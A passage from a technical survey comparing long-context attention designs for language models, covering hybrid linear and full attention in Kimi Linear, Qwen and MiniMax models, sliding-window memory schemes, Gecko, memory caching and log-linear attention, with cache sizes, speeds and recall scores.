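Kimi Linear trails full attention on three of these eight tasks, although Zhang and colleagues write that it beats full attention on all the tasks they evaluated. Its lead also depends on omitting position encoding from its full-attention layers. With the usual encoding in those layers, it averaged 51.8, slightly below the full-attention model.

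Kimi Linear's cache is up to 75% smaller than the full-attention model's, as the layer ratio implies. It read a text of one million tokens 2.9 times as fast, but at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens the two models were about equally fast. When writing at a length of one million tokens, Kimi Linear took 1.84 milliseconds per token and the full-attention model took 11.48. Moonshot's claim of a sixfold speedup comes from this comparison, which relies on the smaller cache leaving room for more texts on the GPU. With a single text, Kimi Linear wrote only 2.2 times as fast.

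### Which open models use fixed-state layers

Moonshot has since used the design in Kimi K3, which Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes as essentially a production version of Kimi Linear, with 2.8 trillion parameters instead of 48 billion. *LeapQuant* reports that GLM-5.3-Flash also uses Kimi Delta Attention. AliceAI 80B does too, again with three fixed-state layers for each full-attention layer. Its developers chose Kimi Delta Attention after comparing it with Gated DeltaNet in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports gains of 2 to 6 points in mathematics and 2 to 4 points in information extraction.

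Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 models use Gated DeltaNet. Qwen3.5-4B has 24 fixed-state layers and 8 full-attention layers, the same three-to-one ratio as Kimi Linear. According to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also uses *sparse attention*, in which a small index selects the blocks of earlier tokens that the main attention reads. This saves computation, but the model still has to store the earlier tokens.

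The Qwen hybrids can handle long reasoning. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next solves 98.5% of the AIME 2026 problems in *LeapQuant*'s tests, but these problems are short, so the result doesn't measure recall from a long document. *SpectralShift* (2026) notes that the technical reports for several hybrids, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, contain little information about how their linear-attention layers handle contexts of up to a million tokens. Moonshot's comparison provides more direct evidence on Gated DeltaNet, with the hybrid scoring one point below full attention on long texts.

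Some makers use fewer full-attention layers. Nemotron-3-Super has five fixed-state layers for each full-attention layer, and Ring-2.5-1T has seven. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) estimates that this ratio makes Ring's cache about 8 times smaller, and that storing a compressed vector for each token in the full-attention layers makes it about 36 times smaller in total.

Other models alternate full attention with sliding windows instead of fixed-state layers. *HySparse* (2026) lists gpt-oss, Gemma 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash among them and mentions windows as short as 128 tokens.

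### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax combined linear and full attention in its models MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, then used full attention in all 62 layers of M2. MiniMax (2025) explained the change on 30 October, the day Moonshot released its paper on Kimi Linear.

The team chose full attention for M2 mainly because of quality. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes that small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time, including LongBench. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex multi-hop reasoning. The team built new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computation, which the hybrid was meant to save.

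Sun gives no scores, so the size of the deficit is unknown. MiniMax's earlier hybrids used Lightning Attention, a linear attention without the delta rule, which may have contributed to the deficit. In Moonshot's comparison, Kimi Linear trailed full attention by less than two points on the multi-hop questions of FRAMES.

Moonshot's data contain a small hint that the advantage of hybrids shrinks with scale. *Kimi Linear* fits a curve to the prediction error of each architecture at five model sizes and finds that full attention needs about 16% more computation to match the hybrid. But the full-attention curve falls slightly faster and, if extrapolated, would cross the hybrid's at roughly a hundred times the computation used for each model in the main experiment. A small change in the fit would move that point a long way. Moonshot later built Kimi K3 with this design, which shows that such a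 model can work at that scale, but not how a full-attention version would have compared.

Sun also names three engineering problems with linear attention, all of which he considered solvable. One is sensitivity to rounding, which *LeapQuant* confirms. Storing the state with 16 bits instead of 32 lowered average accuracy from 84.0% to 72.5% when the system rounded after every token. The 8-bit method described earlier avoids this loss. Another problem is speculative decoding, which ReplaySSM now makes much more efficient.

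The third is reusing work when many requests begin with the same text. A system with full attention can cut its saved cache at any token. A fixed state represents the text only up to the moment the system saved it, so the system has to save many states to resume from different points. In the 28-layer example above, saving the states every 1,024 tokens takes 38.5 megabytes each time, on top of 14.7 megabytes of cache. The total of 53 megabytes is only slightly less than the 59 that full attention needs for the same tokens. With 8-bit states, the total falls to about 24 megabytes.

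MiniMax also tried to convert a partly trained model to a mix of full attention and sliding windows, but performance dropped noticeably as texts got longer. Sun attributes this to attention heads that learn to retrieve earlier text early in pretraining and hardly change afterwards. The result resembles the weak results from retrofitted transformers described earlier, and it provides little evidence about hybrids trained in their final form from the start.

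MiniMax later tried to reduce computation with sparse attention instead. In May 2026, ahead of its M3 model, its head of research and development posted a diagram of the design. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) quotes the diagram's speedups at one million tokens as 9.7 times for reading and 15.6 times for writing.

### Keeping recent text exactly and compressing the rest

A hybrid's storage stops growing if sliding windows replace its full-attention layers, as Hartl and colleagues note. *Artificial Hippocampus Networks for Efficient Long-Context Modeling* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines a sliding window and a fixed-size state in every layer. Each layer stores the keys and values of the most recent $W$ tokens. When a token leaves this window, the layer writes its key and value into the state and deletes the originals. The output is the sum of what the layer reads from the window and from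 the state. Storage is proportional to $W$, whatever the length of the text, and computation is proportional to $NW$.

The team added such states to already trained Qwen2.5 models and trained only the new parts, 0.2 to 0.4% of the parameters, to reproduce the output of the model with full attention. With a window of 32,768 tokens and a text of 128,000 tokens, the 3-billion-parameter version needed 26% of the original cache and 59% of the computation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the state contains as many numbers as the cache for 448 tokens, but it replaces the cache for about 95,000.

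Averaged over eight needle tests in RULER at 128,000 tokens, the 7B model found 71.4% of the needles with full attention and 21.8% with the window alone. Adding the state to the window left the average at 21.8%, which is close to the share of the text that the window covers.

The state helped more with questions about documents. With a window of 8,192 tokens, it raised the 7B model's average on six LongBench tasks from 38.5 to 40.6, and its score on the multi-hop questions in MuSiQue from 22.3 to 26.8. The state seems to carry some useful information about the earlier text, though not exact strings. Fang and colleagues also report that using the state beats full attention on LV-Eval, a set of long-text questions, but the 3B model scored 5.9 out of 100 with the state and 4.4 with full attention. The full-attention model was also reading four times as much text as it could handle reliably.

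Here too, whether the model used its memory depended on how it was trained. When the window stayed the same length during training, the LongBench average was 38.5, no better than without the state. Varying the window's length raised the average to 40.6.

In *Gecko*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name from scratch. It attends to the current chunk of 2,048 tokens and the one before it. Everything older goes into a matrix in each layer. The model's storage is also constant, and its computation is proportional to $N$.

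Gecko has no decay gate that deliberately clears old content. Leaving out a correction like that of the delta rule, its update is a running average,

$$S_k = (1-a_k)\,S_{k-1} + a_k\,(\text{content of chunk } k),$$

where $a_k$ is the new chunk's share of the total weight so far. (The actual model computes a separate share for each entry of the key.) If all chunks have equal weight, $a_k = 1/k$, and after 100 chunks each one contributes 1%, the first as much as the last. The averaging avoids favouring recent chunks, but every chunk's share gets smaller as the text grows, and interference remains.

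Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Gecko on two trillion tokens, the same data they used for comparison with Llama 2. It retrieved a passkey from repetitive text almost perfectly up to 16,000 tokens, four times the reach of its attention. In ordinary essays, it retrieved every planted item at 8,000 tokens and did slightly worse at 16,000. The matrix may not account for all of this retrieval, because the 32 stacked layers also extend the reach of the attention window. Gecko's predictions kept improving on books of up to four million tokens, but good prediction is weak evidence that a model can recall earlier text.

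### Letting the state grow

A recurrent model can also save copies of its state as it reads. In *Memory Caching*, Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the text into segments of $C$ tokens and store the state at the end of each one. To process a token, the model reads from its current state $S_t$ and from all the stored states $S^{(i)}$:

$$o_t = g_t\,S_t q_t + \sum_i g_t^{(i)}\, S^{(i)} q_t.$$

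The weight $g_t^{(i)}$ depends on how similar the current token is to the average of segment $i$. These weights are essential for matrix states because, if they were all 1, the model could add the stored matrices together in advance and keep only a single matrix of fixed size.

Every token reads all $N/C$ stored states, so computation grows as $N^2/C$, which is still quadratic but with a smaller constant. A 128 by 128 matrix takes as much space as the keys and values of 64 tokens, so segments of 256 tokens reduce storage to a quarter of a full cache with the same number of heads. Segments shorter than 64 tokens would take more space than full attention, and some of the tested segments had only 16. States that are small networks can be larger still. One variant reduces computation by reading only the few segments that best match the current token, but to choose them it has to compare the token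 with a short summary of every segment.

*Log-linear attention*, a 2025 design, stores states at several time scales. It divides the text into segments whose lengths are powers of two, longest first. After 37 tokens the segments have 32, 4 and 1 tokens. The next token starts another segment of length 1, which merges with the last one to give 32, 4 and 2. A text of up to a million tokens needs at most 20 states, so storage grows as $\log N$ and computation as $N \log N$. The drawback is that a single state can represent half the text.

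Behrouz and colleagues tested these designs on models trained on 16,000-token texts. The table shows how often the models found a number hidden in natural text. All rows except the last use deep linear attention, whose state is a small network updated without the delta rule's correction. The log-linear row uses the team's modified version, which also weights segments by similarity.

| Memory | Storage | Computation | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 |
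|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed state | Constant | $N$ | 79.6 | 42.6 | 28.2 |
| Log-linear | $\log N$ | $N \log N$ | 87.6 | 70.4 | 18.0 |
| Stored states, reading a few | $N/C$ | $N$, plus selection | 89.2 | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| Stored states, reading all | $N/C$ | $N^2/C$ | 94.6 | 82.8 | 54.8 |
| Full attention | $N$ | $N^2$ | 100 | 98.8 | 94.2 |

More storage usually improves recall, but the update rule matters at least as much. Titans, which corrects errors as it writes, retrieved 75.4% of the needles at 16,000 tokens with a single fixed state, compared with 54.8% for deep linear attention with all its stored states. Adding stored states to Titans raised its score to 88.2%.

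Stored states also helped Titans extract facts from documents. At 16,000 tokens its score on FDA rose from 32.5% to 52.6%, against 71.0% for the transformer. Behrouz and colleagues report that on LongBench every version with stored states improved on its original, but Titans' average over the 14 tasks rose only from 19.5 to 19.8. Its score on multi-hop questions from HotpotQA rose from 15.6 to 21.4, while its score for classifying questions from labelled examples fell from 37.1 to 14.8.
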